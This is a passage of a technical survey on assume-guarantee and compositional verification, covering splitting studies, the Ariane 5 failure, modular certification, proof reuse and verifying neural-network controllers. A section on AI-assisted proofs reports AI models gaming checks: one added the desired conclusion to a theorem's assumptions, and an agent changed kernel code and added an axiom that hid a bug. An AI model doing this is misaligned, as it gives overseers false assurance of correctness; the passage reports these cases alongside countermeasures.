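Each additional user multiplied the time for the split check by less than three. Going from three users to four multiplied the time to check the whole system by 13, and going from four to five multiplied it by 19. The split check's slower growth is what one would hope for, but it was the only clear advantage. The study covered 16 cases across three systems, and checking the whole system was faster in all 15 cases where it finished. In three of those 15, the split check didn't finish.

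The cases chosen were somewhat unfavourable to splitting. For two of the systems, a model of a gas station and a user interface called Chiron, the researchers chose properties on which learning was already known to do badly. They note that learning had done better than monolithic verification on most of the 13 properties in an earlier study of these systems.

### The case against splitting

In *Breaking up is hard to do*, a more systematic study from the same year, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tried every way of dividing each system in a set into two parts, using two different verifiers. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than monolithic verification in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger. The study calls these results "discouraging". It is stronger evidence than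 a handful of successful examples, because an unlucky choice of division can't explain the poor results.

Trying every split is impractical because a system with n modules can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten modules. The choice of split matters a great deal. For one Chiron property with five copies of a repeated component, Păsăreanu and colleagues' method failed when they treated the modules as a chain. With a good two-way split, it needed an assumption of just three states and took 18 seconds, but checking the whole system took 1.5 seconds. *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* (Nam and Alur, 2006) was an early attempt to automate the choice of split as well as the assumptions.

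People who worked on proofs by hand had already met a similar problem. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on "abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for the real components. Comparing a component with its stand-in often required further auxiliary modules, which needed abstractions of their own. Learning algorithms automate part of this work, but they can't find a simple assumption if none exists for the chosen split.

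Lamport, who had developed some of the circular rules with Abadi, made a more basic objection in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, written for a 1997 symposium. He argued that systems are the wrong thing to split. People design a mutual exclusion algorithm by finding a global invariant, a condition on the state of the whole system, and showing that every action preserves it, not by designing each process alone and hoping that the combination works. In the lock example, with a well-behaved environment, the invariant could be that anyone in a critical section holds the lock and at most one party holds it. This is true at the start, every action keeps it true, and it implies mutual exclusion.

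A proof of this kind also breaks into smaller pieces, roughly one for each action. Lamport considers splitting by component just one very constrained way to break up a proof, and usually an unnatural one that creates extra work. But he accepts the extra work if a computer can do it, especially when each process is simple enough for model checking. His objection therefore applies mainly to proofs done by hand. For automated proofs, the measured amount of computation is what matters, and the 2008 results suggest that splitting seldom reduces it by much.

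### Combining invariants with contracts

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) combine the two approaches. They search for an inductive invariant, which must be true at the start, remain true after every step, and imply the required property. Such invariants can cover systems with any number of participants, which ordinary model checking generally can't. But they tend to be long and complicated, because every step of the whole system has to preserve them. Dardik and Kang therefore give each component a contract and look for a local invariant that only that component's steps must preserve, given the contract's assumption. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

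The first test was Two Phase Commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to commit or abort a transaction. An existing tool, Endive, took 34.8 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol. It took 15.4, 30.4 and 6.1 seconds for the three parts, about 52 seconds in total. Splitting was therefore faster only if the three searches ran in parallel, and then by about an eighth.

The second test was a protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of data consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol and on two of its three parts, so Dardik and Kang wrote the invariants for those by hand. The machine-checked proof for the whole protocol has 1,686 steps, while the proofs for the parts have 61, 123 and 188, or 372 in total. This is a much larger gain than in the first test, though a proof's length also depends on how it is written. The step counts also leave out the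 work of choosing the split and writing the assumptions that link the parts, which Dardik and Kang did by hand in both tests. They describe automating the writing of assumptions as a significant research problem in its own right.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) extends L* to programs with unlimited data, which exchange messages and do arithmetic on variables. For such programs, W may be too complex for any finite-state machine, so L* might never reach it. The paper's procedure still always finishes if the system is correct. If the system is faulty, the procedure changes M₂ and tries again. In one example, M₂ passes a password to M₁, which doubles it, and a password of 2⁶³ causes an overflow. The tool adds a condition that the password be below 2⁶³, then proves the repaired system correct. Most of the paper's examples needed two to five rounds, though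 some kinds of repair can go on forever.

### Value beyond computing time

Comparisons like the one for the K9 rover count all the work of finding an assumption against a single proof, although the assumption remains available for later ones. Frenkel and colleagues point out that if someone replaces M₂, it is enough to check that the new component satisfies the old assumption, without analysing M₁ again.

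Suppliers can also work from a quotient, the contract for a missing component. It is closely related to the weakest assumption, but is derived from other contracts rather than from a finished component. Narter and colleagues apply it to emergency braking. Suppose the car's speed in metres per second must never exceed the distance to the obstacle in metres, minus one. The vehicle follows commands to within half a metre per second, so the limit holds if the supervisor keeps each commanded speed at or below the distance minus 1.5. To ensure progress, the supervisor must also command at least 2 metres per second infinitely often while the road is clear. A supplier could build the supervisor from these conditions and the vehicle's contract, without seeing how the vehicle works.

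Contracts can also show which parts of a design are safe to change. In the MongoDB protocol, the component that handles elections guarantees at most one leader per term, and the component that stores the log relies on this. Dardik and Kang suggest that engineers could therefore introduce a different election scheme, as long as it keeps that guarantee. The global invariant contains the same fact but doesn't show which component provides it and which needs it.

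Reuse still takes some work each time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns commitments by AI agents, finds that reusing arguments about modules reduces repeated verification, but that compatibility checks still depend on the particular combination of modules. Neither Păsăreanu and colleagues nor Dardik and Kang measured the total work over a series of uses, so their results don't show how many times an assumption must be reused to save as much work as it took to find.

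## What has to be checked again when a verified component is reused or changed?

On 4 June 1996, software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4 caused the first Ariane 5 rocket to break up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) shows which assumption failed and why nobody noticed.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

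Part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, and it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

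The function calculated the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded 32,767, the largest value that integer can hold. The conversion raised an error, and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

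In contract terms, the unit guaranteed correct flight data on the assumption that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits while the alignment function ran. Ariane 4's trajectory satisfied that assumption with margin to spare. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the assumption failed even though the software was essentially the same.

Engineers had known that an overflow was possible. They had analysed every operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of these and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's load below 80%. They reasoned that the three values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found several reasons why nobody revisited this reasoning for Ariane 5:

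- The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.
- The source code did not explain why some variables had no protection, and the sheer volume of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers.
- The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but not with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.
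- In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced both units with software stand-ins. They had originally planned to include the real units but dropped this in 1992.

Jézéquel and Meyer, in *Put it in the contract*, call the failure a "reuse specification error". The 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code, where they argue it should have been stated as a precondition. A precondition would have shown the assumption to anyone reusing the module, but someone would still have had to compare it with the new trajectory. Checking it only in flight would have achieved little, because the computer did detect the overflow and its specified response was to shut down.

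That response depended on a second assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults and so leave the backup unit healthy. A design error affects both units if they run the same software on the same flight. *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement by the European Space Agency (ESA), announced corrections for both problems. The alignment function would stop after lift-off, and an error would no longer shut down the processor. ESA also wanted better information from equipment makers about how their units behave normally and in failure, and from system designers about how they will use the units in flight.

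### What survives each kind of change

A proof built from contracts depends on several conditions, and a change usually affects only some of them. Each component must fulfil its contract, each assumption must follow from the neighbours' guarantees or the system's assumption, and the guarantees together must imply the system's requirement. The real environment must satisfy the system's assumption, the verifier must be sound, and the hardware must behave as modelled.

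| What changes | What survives | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A component, with its contract unchanged | All proofs about other components and about how the contracts fit together | Whether the new version fulfils the contract |
| A neighbour's guarantee | The component's own proof | Whether the new guarantee still implies the component's assumption, and whether the system still meets its requirement |
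| The environment | All proofs about components and contracts | Whether the new surroundings satisfy the system's assumption |
| The requirement | All proofs about components and their assumptions | Whether the guarantees imply the new requirement |
| The verifier, after someone finds a fault in it | Results that a sound checker can confirm from a stored proof | All other results that could depend on the fault |
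| The platform | Proofs about the model | Whether the new hardware, compiler or number format matches the model |

A retrained neural network counts as a changed component, even if its code is the same.

A component's proof remains valid when its environment changes, because the triple ⟨A, M, G⟩ is a claim about every possible environment. But if the new environment violates A, the triple no longer shows that G holds, as happened with Ariane's inertial software.

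If component B's assumption no longer holds, its guarantee can't be relied on, and any assumption that depended on that guarantee must be checked again. In a chain, this affects only components further along, but in a circular proof it can affect every component, because the induction uses both premises at every step. If M₂ changes and no longer satisfies its premise, the conclusion about M₁ is no longer supported, even though M₁ and its own premise have not changed.

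An engineer can replace a component without rechecking the rest of the proof if the new contract refines the old one, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less.

A replacement can also be safe without passing this test. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, A accepts any input below 20. Suppose a supplier offers a version of A that works only for inputs below 10. Its contract does not refine the old one because it assumes more about the input, but the new version still works in this system, which never sends A an input above 9. If refinement fails, the engineer has to repeat the checks for the particular system, but may still be able to use the component.

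Refinement also compares only what the contracts contain. If a neighbouring component relies on behaviour that the old component's contract didn't include, such as a quick response, a replacement can pass the refinement check and still break the system. Likewise, comparing contracts could not have revealed Ariane's 16-bit limit if the contracts omitted it.

### Two changes to the three-component example

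In the original example, the system accepts whole numbers below 10 and must keep its output below 50. Component A's output is less than twice its input. B takes A's output as its input, and its own output is less than that input plus 15. C adds the outputs of A and B. These contracts limit the system's output to at most 48.

Suppose a new version of A guarantees only an output below twice its input *plus 3*. For an input of 9, A's output can now be 20. But B's contract assumes an input below 20, so it no longer guarantees anything, and the system's output has no proved limit. B's proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover an input of 20.

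Verifying B again for inputs up to 20 would discharge the assumption, but the system could still violate its requirement, because B's output could then be 34, for a total of 54. A much smaller change to A could also violate the requirement. If A guaranteed an output below twice its input plus 1, its output would be at most 18 and B's assumption would hold, but the total could reach exactly 50. Only a check of the system's requirement would reject this version, because it would pass a check of the interfaces.

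Another option is to restrict the system's input. With inputs below 8, the "plus 3" version of A outputs at most 16 and B at most 30, so the total is at most 46. The components then need no new proofs, but whoever supplies the system's input has to meet a stricter condition.

Now suppose an engineer reuses the original contracts unchanged in a system whose signals can be fractions. For inputs below 10, A's output is below 20, so B's assumption still holds. B's output is below 35, and the total is below 20 + 35 = 55. This is the best bound that can be proved from the contracts, and it exceeds the required 50.

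Allowing fractions as well as whole numbers raises the bound from 48 to 55. The largest whole-number input below 10 is 9, but a fractional input can be arbitrarily close to 10. Each extra unit of input adds up to 4 units of output, so this change adds 4 to the bound. The other 3 units come from the "less than" signs. When one whole number is less than another, they differ by at least 1, but with fractions the difference can be arbitrarily small. Losing that difference of 1 adds 2 units for A, because A's output reaches C both directly and through B, and 1 unit for B.

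In this version, every component fulfils its contract and every assumption holds, but the system can still violate its requirement. The engineer could make it safe again by limiting the input to 8.75, which keeps the output strictly below 4 × 8.75 + 15 = 50. The formulas in the contracts look the same whether the signals are whole numbers or fractions, so a sealed result must also record the type of number.

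### When components fail

These examples assume that every component fulfils its contract, but the safety case for an aircraft also has to cover components that fail. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) considers whether a supplier could certify a piece of aircraft software once and reuse the argument on other aircraft. At the time, regulators certified each aircraft only as a whole. Manufacturers were replacing separate computers for each function, such as the autopilot, with shared computers that run several functions, and they wanted to reuse certification work along with the software.

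Rushby distinguishes verification, which shows that things work correctly, from certification, which must also show that they can't go badly wrong even when other things are going wrong. Concorde's tyres, for example, normally interact with the rest of the aircraft by bearing its weight and by giving off heat after the undercarriage retracts. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. No description of the normal interface would include that hazard, and the hazard might not exist on another aircraft. Rushby concludes that certifying arbitrary parts separately is infeasible, and limits the proposal to software functions that share computing resources. Each function is still certified for a particular aircraft, but using assumptions about the other functions.

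These assumptions have to describe how the other functions behave after a failure. For example, the software for a thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, may use sensor data from the engine controller. The reverser software's normal contract assumes that this data is correct. It also needs an abnormal contract, under which it detects missing or corrupt data and responds safely. The engine controller must also offer some guarantee when its own software fails, perhaps that a mechanical backup will shut the engine down safely.

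This reasoning requires that a failed component can affect others only by supplying bad data or doing its job badly. Rushby uses the term "partitioning" for the separation this requires. A failed component must not be able to change another's private variables, interfere with its computations, or cut it off from its sensors and communications. Something outside the components has to enforce this, because a failed component may not stay within its limits. Physically separate computers used to provide much of this protection. On a shared platform, the underlying communication system has to provide it, and certifiers have to examine that system too.

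The table of changes above also depends on partitioning. If components can interfere in ways their contracts don't mention, a change to one can invalidate the proofs of others without violating any stated assumption. Ariane's inertial units lacked internal partitioning, so an error in an alignment function that wasn't needed after lift-off could stop the processor that calculated the rocket's orientation. The Inquiry Board recommended confining such errors to individual tasks wherever technically feasible.

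Even with partitioning, one failure can cascade through the contracts, which Rushby calls the domino effect. Suppose a fault forces the engine controller to fall back to a weaker guarantee. The thrust reverser relied on the stronger one, so it falls back too. If the engine controller relied on the reverser's original guarantee, it may have to fall back further, and so on.

To prevent it, Rushby assigns levels to the guarantees, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for more serious degradation, and grades internal faults on the same scale. Each component then has to satisfy this condition:

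*If its internal faults are at level i, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee of level i or better, then it also delivers a guarantee of level i or better.*

A level 1 fault then can never push another component down to level 2. The argument is circular because the components rely on each other, and Rushby warns that such reasoning can be unsound if done carelessly.

Some familiar design habits make cascades more likely. For example, a component that waits for an acknowledgement whenever it sends data could wait forever if the receiver has failed, even though waiting might seem safer. Rushby therefore advises that no component should let another control its progress. The proposal is informal, and Rushby leaves the mathematical analysis of its soundness to later work.

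### Reusing assumptions between revisions

When a change requires new proofs, the old ones can still save time. *Learning-based Assume-Guarantee Regression Verification* (He, Mao and Wang, 2016) reuses learned assumptions from one revision of a system to the next. The assumption is a simplified stand-in for one component, M₀. A program checks that the stand-in allows everything M₀ can do, and that the stand-in and the other component, M₁, together have the required property.

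A 2005 technique by Sharygina, Chaki and colleagues could reuse such an assumption only as a whole, and only if M₀ stayed the same and the new M₁ could do everything the old one could. Because real revisions often change both components, He and colleagues divide the assumption into small formulas and learn each one separately. When a new revision arrives, their program compares the formulas that describe M₀ before and after. If a formula is equivalent to the old one, the program restores what it had learned about it. Otherwise, it starts that formula from scratch.

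One example is an email system with two clients. If both clients send at the same moment, neither receives the other's message. The revised system uses a "turn" variable to decide who goes first. This changes both clients, so the 2005 technique could not reuse anything. But four formulas describe each client, giving the initial value and update rule for its state and for its message flag. Only the update rule for the state has changed, so the program can reuse its work on the other three.

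He and colleagues tested the method on 1,018 verification tasks, from 108 revisions of seven models. For five of the models, including two protocols for keeping processor caches consistent and the guidance requirements for a Space Shuttle autopilot, they generated small random changes. For the other two, a telephone system and a lift, they added whole features. On average, reuse cut the time for checking a revision from 112.6 seconds to 32.5, a speedup of 3.47. The benefit depended heavily on whether the property was true before and after the change:

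| Property before → after | Tasks | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True → true | 623 | 98.2 s | 23.8 s | 4.12 |
| True → false | 51 | 229.3 s | 130.9 s | 1.75 |
| False → true | 31 | 40.0 s | 67.9 s | 0.59 |
| False → false | 314 | 128.8 s | 30.0 s | 4.29 |

(The tasks add up to 1,019 because the paper's total for the first row is one too high.)

Reuse made verification slower when a revision fixed a fault. He and colleagues suggest that an assumption only good enough to expose a fault is of little use in proving that the fault has gone. This exception is inconvenient because developers particularly want to check a system after repairing it, but the finding rests on just 31 tasks. Results also varied widely around the averages. For the lift, reuse made the true-to-true cases 139 times faster, while for the autopilot it nearly doubled the time for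 the false-to-false cases.

In the best cases, the old assumption worked without further learning. This was true for 15 of the 19 tasks on a model of a bus arbiter, which decides which device may use a shared connection. The program still checks the old assumption against the new revision, so reusing it affects how long verification takes but not whether the answer is correct.

The study compares learning with reuse to learning without it, but not to monolithic verification, which often beat learned assumptions in the 2008 experiments. The speedup of 3.47 therefore doesn't show that learning with reuse is the fastest way to check a revision.

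### When AI repairs the proofs

By 2026, AI agents had made new proofs much easier to write. Much of this work uses proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which mechanically check every step of a formal proof. An engineer can let an AI system propose any proof, because the proof assistant will reject it if it is invalid.

A proof that a program is correct often needs repair even when a change leaves the program's behaviour the same. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small programs in ways that provably preserved their behaviour, then rechecked the unchanged proofs. When they moved the body of a function into a helper function, only about 2% of the human-written reference proofs still passed, along with 10% to 25% of those by three specialised AI provers. But for structural changes like this one, replacing a single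 name repaired 51 of 54 eligible failures among the reference proofs and 58 of 85 among the AI proofs. A proof that stops working after a change is therefore poor evidence that the program is wrong. The programs tested were very simple, though, and half of those with reference proofs had at most one line of code to verify.

AI agents can now also maintain proofs of much larger systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The theorem is about the compiled program, so even a small edit to the source can change the machine code that the proofs describe. Proofs also have to be revised when the hardware model changes. When they adopted a model in which a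 processor core can read out-of-date values from memory, an agent had to adapt the proofs about the kernel's buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks. The agent struggled for about two days, then finished in about two hours after two other agents helped revise its plan.

Changing a specification took longer than any other part of the work, because so many files depended on it. This fits the case analysis above, where a change spreads to other components if it alters the contract and otherwise stays local. If the specifications between parts of the kernel don't fit together, the proof assistant rejects the final theorem, which limits the danger of mistakes in them. But it can't check whether the final theorem is the right one to prove, or whether the model of the processor matches real hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested the model against an emulator, a physical board and a simulated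 processor design.

A successful check can also depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to its neighbours on both sides. They worked in Verus, a verifier for Rust that lets users insert statements it accepts without proof. Over four phases, the number of these assumptions fell from 75 to 11. The final result was "45 verified, 0 errors", but it still depended on the 11 unproved assumptions, which a record containing only that message would omit.

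An AI system can also make a proof pass by changing what it proves. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to repair twelve broken Isabelle proofs under several conditions, in 180 runs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of these the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone. In one, it had added the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, which made the proof trivial. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify one function in xv6, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug it had not spotted.

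Simple checks can catch much of this. Woodcock and colleagues compare the protected text before and after each repair, byte for byte. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it produced no violations and 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 valid repairs when it could edit the whole file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich automatically report every axiom their main theorem depends on.

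An assumption that was true of an earlier version but has since become false is harder to catch. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes a case in a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory no longer in use. The original proof assumed that older objects never point to younger ones, which was true as long as programs could not modify objects after creating them. A new version allowed modification and kept a record of every pointer from an older object to a younger one, so the assumption no longer held. OpenAI's Codex proposed assuming instead that every such pointer appears in the record, and Wang accepted this after reviewing what it meant.

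Rocq accepted the repaired main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found the old assumption still in the specification of the C code. With that assumption, the verified result would have covered only programs that never used the new feature as intended. The assumption came from the earlier proof, not from Codex, and no proof check could have flagged it, because a theorem with an unnecessarily strong assumption can still be proved. The repair took 415 human prompts and about 59 hours of active work by Codex, and much of Wang's effort went into reviewing definitions, assumptions and theorem statements.

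Making proofs easier to produce would have helped Ariane 5 only if engineers had chosen the right property to prove. An AI prover that started from the Ariane 4 specification could have proved the inertial software correct again, still assuming that the horizontal bias fits into 16 bits. If engineers had instead asked for a proof that the conversion never overflows, with no assumption about the trajectory, the attempt would have failed and shown them the missing condition. To check that condition, they would then have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the requirements.

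## How is a system verified when one of its components is a neural network?

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a taxiway. To apply the basic assume-guarantee rule, engineers could split this system into two parts, the controller with the aircraft and the camera with the network. They know how to model the first part. For the second, they would have to define in terms of pixels what it means to see the taxiway correctly, which is as hard as doing so for a red light. They would also need an exact model of the camera and of everything that affects its pictures, such as the weather, the light and skid marks on the ground.

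One approach leaves the network out of the analysis and uses the rest of the system to work out which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network. From each picture, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

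To make model checking possible, the researchers divide positions into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line. They divide headings in the same way, at about 11.7 degrees. This gives nine possible true states and nine possible estimates. They first check the controller and aircraft with perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state. The model checker finds no errors, so any remaining danger comes from wrong estimates. They then allow any estimate at any time and use the 2002 method, with two small changes, to compute the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe. First, the assumption may restrict only the estimates, because the network can't change the aircraft's current state. Second, the assumption may mention only part of the interface, which matters for the monitor described below.

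The result has seven states. The controller turns the nine estimates into three commands, so the assumption only has to distinguish three groups of estimates:

| True position and heading | Estimate leads to "go straight" | Estimate leads to "turn left" | Estimate leads to "turn right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | No change | Now left, pointing left | Now right, pointing right |
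| Right, pointing right | Forbidden | Now right, pointing straight | Forbidden |
| Right, pointing straight | No change | Now centre, pointing left | Forbidden |
| Centre, pointing left | Now left, pointing left | Forbidden | Now centre, pointing straight |

The other three states are mirror images of the last three rows. The assumption allows many errors. For example, if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the only safe command is to turn left. Three estimates produce that command: the correct one and two wrong ones, "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight".

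The assumption stays small as the intervals get finer. Going from three position intervals to 101 increases the model of the controller and aircraft from 99 states to 92,709, but the assumption for 101 intervals has only 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. Across the seven sizes tested, the assumption grew by three states for each added interval.

### An assumption that the network does not meet

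This calculation establishes one premise of the basic rule, that the controller and aircraft are safe if the assumption holds. Nobody proved the other premise, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. Their measurements show that the network violates the assumption.

They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to estimate how often it confuses one state with another, then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the probability of a violation. The probability approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply a probability of about 8% within the first two estimates and 49% within ten. Much of this comes from one kind of error. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimates 30% of the time that it is pointing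 left, which usually makes the controller turn right unnecessarily. The assumption allows that turn from the centre but requires the next command to be a left turn, which TaxiNet's estimate produces only 74% of the time. These figures treat errors on successive images as independent. A real network may repeat an error when successive images look alike, which would change the probabilities.

The assumption is still useful in two ways. First, it can serve as a run-time monitor, a program that follows the table above and switches the aircraft to a safe fallback state when a forbidden estimate arrives. The network and monitor together satisfy the assumption by construction, so the basic rule applies. The model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either safety requirement. This guarantee depends on the aircraft behaving as modelled and on the fallback being safe. The system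 also stops operating once the monitor intervenes, as Păsăreanu's slides for a talk on the same work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note. A 49% chance of stopping within ten estimates would make the aircraft impractical.

The assumption can also supply requirements for training and testing the network. Each requirement lists the acceptable estimates for a single true state, such as the three estimates for an aircraft that is on the right and pointing right, so a tester can check it on one labelled image instead of a whole sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that always met these requirements would satisfy the assumption. The requirements are more lenient than ordinary accuracy because they allow harmless errors. The project's industrial partner uses them to help decide what to require of the network, but the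 researchers left training with them to future work. Passing such tests on a finite set of images would not prove that the network satisfies the assumption.

### What the monitor can observe

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the assumption for two interfaces, one with both the true states and the network's estimates, and one with only the estimates. They derive the test requirements from the first. The monitor has to use the second, because the aircraft usually has only the network's estimates of its position.

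A monitor that observes only estimates can never be more permissive than one that also observes true states. It usually has to be stricter, because it must forbid any estimate that would be dangerous in at least one true state consistent with the estimates so far.

In the TaxiNet model, the restriction doesn't make the monitor any less permissive, because the aircraft starts in a known state and each command has exactly one outcome. The monitor can therefore work out the true state from the estimates. But suppose a gust could push the aircraft to the right while it was going straight along the centre. After a "go straight" command, it might be in the centre or on the right. Turning right is safe from the centre but not from the right. A monitor that observed the true position could allow the turn in the centre, but one that observed only estimates would always have to forbid it. With enough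 uncertainty of this kind, no sequence of estimates is safe, and the assumption forbids everything. Another sensor could make the monitor more permissive, but the safety of the aircraft would then depend on that sensor too.

### Networks that steer

In other systems, the network itself chooses the commands. If its inputs are a few measurements instead of an image, a verifier can analyse it together with a model of the vehicle. Long journeys are then the main obstacle. At each step, the verifier computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in and possibly some it could not. These extra states accumulate from step to step, until the set includes a crash even if the real vehicle is safe.

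Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this by dividing the journey into stages. They use a simulation of the F1/10, an autonomous racing car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Its track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind has a precondition, which describes the states in which the car may enter, and a postcondition, which describes the states in which it leaves. There are two things to prove:

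- From every state that meets a segment's precondition, the car reaches a state that meets its postcondition without hitting a wall.
- Every state that meets a segment's postcondition also meets the precondition of any segment that could come next.

Together, these show that the car safely completes every track built from the five kinds of segment, including tracks that nobody has simulated. The argument is like a chain of contracts, except that the stages follow each other in time. The over-approximation also restarts in each segment, so the excess has less time to build up.

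Ivanov and colleagues trained one network for 90-degree turns and straights, and another for 120-degree turns. Other networks use LiDAR readings to decide which kind of segment the car is in. These networks can make mistakes, for example because a sharp turn looks like a straight until the corner is in range. The proofs therefore cover the whole controller, including what happens after a wrong decision. This makes the result stronger but limits reuse, because retraining the networks that recognise segments would require repeating the proofs for every segment.

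A program finds the preconditions and postconditions by simulating the car from many starting states and fitting the smallest boxes consistent with the results. The verifier then tries to prove that slightly larger boxes are valid. The fitted precondition is narrow, requiring the car to enter each segment of a 1.5-metre-wide track between 75 and 83 centimetres from the left wall, at 2.4 metres per second, and within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead.

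Even with this narrow range, verification took a lot of computation. The researchers had to split the starting region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, and each piece took between 6 and 12 hours on average. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, which they ran in parallel on an 80-core machine. Analysing the networks took only about 5% of this time. One major reason verification took so long was the number of separate cases that arise when a laser beam could reach more than one wall.

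Another was timing. The controller reads its sensors ten times a second, so the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller responds. When the researchers ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and the total verification time fell by a factor of about 175, to about 210 hours.

Straights can be any length above a minimum, so verifying them required a proof by induction. The car first settles into a range of positions and angles, then keeps returning to it as it moves forward.

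Splitting the task helped with training too. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks of several sizes to drive one whole track, and none completed a lap safely. But all these results come from simulation, and the proofs assume that the car's position determines the LiDAR readings, with no noise.

### Joining a proof about the network to a proof about the system

It is also possible to prove something about the network alone and use it as an assumption in a proof about everything else. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, express this as:

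ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

Here N is the network, S is the software around it, W is a model of the physical world, and Φ is the property required of the whole system. The condition ψ relates the network's outputs to its inputs and serves as the assumption in the basic rule. A network verifier proves ψ(N), and a proof assistant (interactive theorem prover) checks the rest of the proof.

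The first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The condition ψ is that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the output is within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀.

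This is enough to keep the car less than 3 units from the middle of the road. If the sensor were perfect and the output were exactly x₁ − 2x₀, the output would cancel the car's present displacement and the present wind. At the next step, the car would be off centre only by the change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors can add up to 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's deviation adds less than 1.25, so the total is less than 3. The next sensor reading is then less than 3.25 from zero, so ψ applies again. By induction over time steps, the bound holds for a journey of any length. According to Daggitt and colleagues, automated tools that track the whole system step by step rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

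The two proofs have to be about the same thing, but the proof about the car uses physical positions, while this network takes rescaled inputs. The software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8, so −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and 3.25 becomes 0.90625. *Vehicle* (2024) calls this kind of mismatch the "embedding gap". An engineer who wrote the specification separately for each tool might leave out the brackets in one version, giving x + 4/8. The proof assistant would then rely on a property that the network verifier had never checked, and both tools could still report success.

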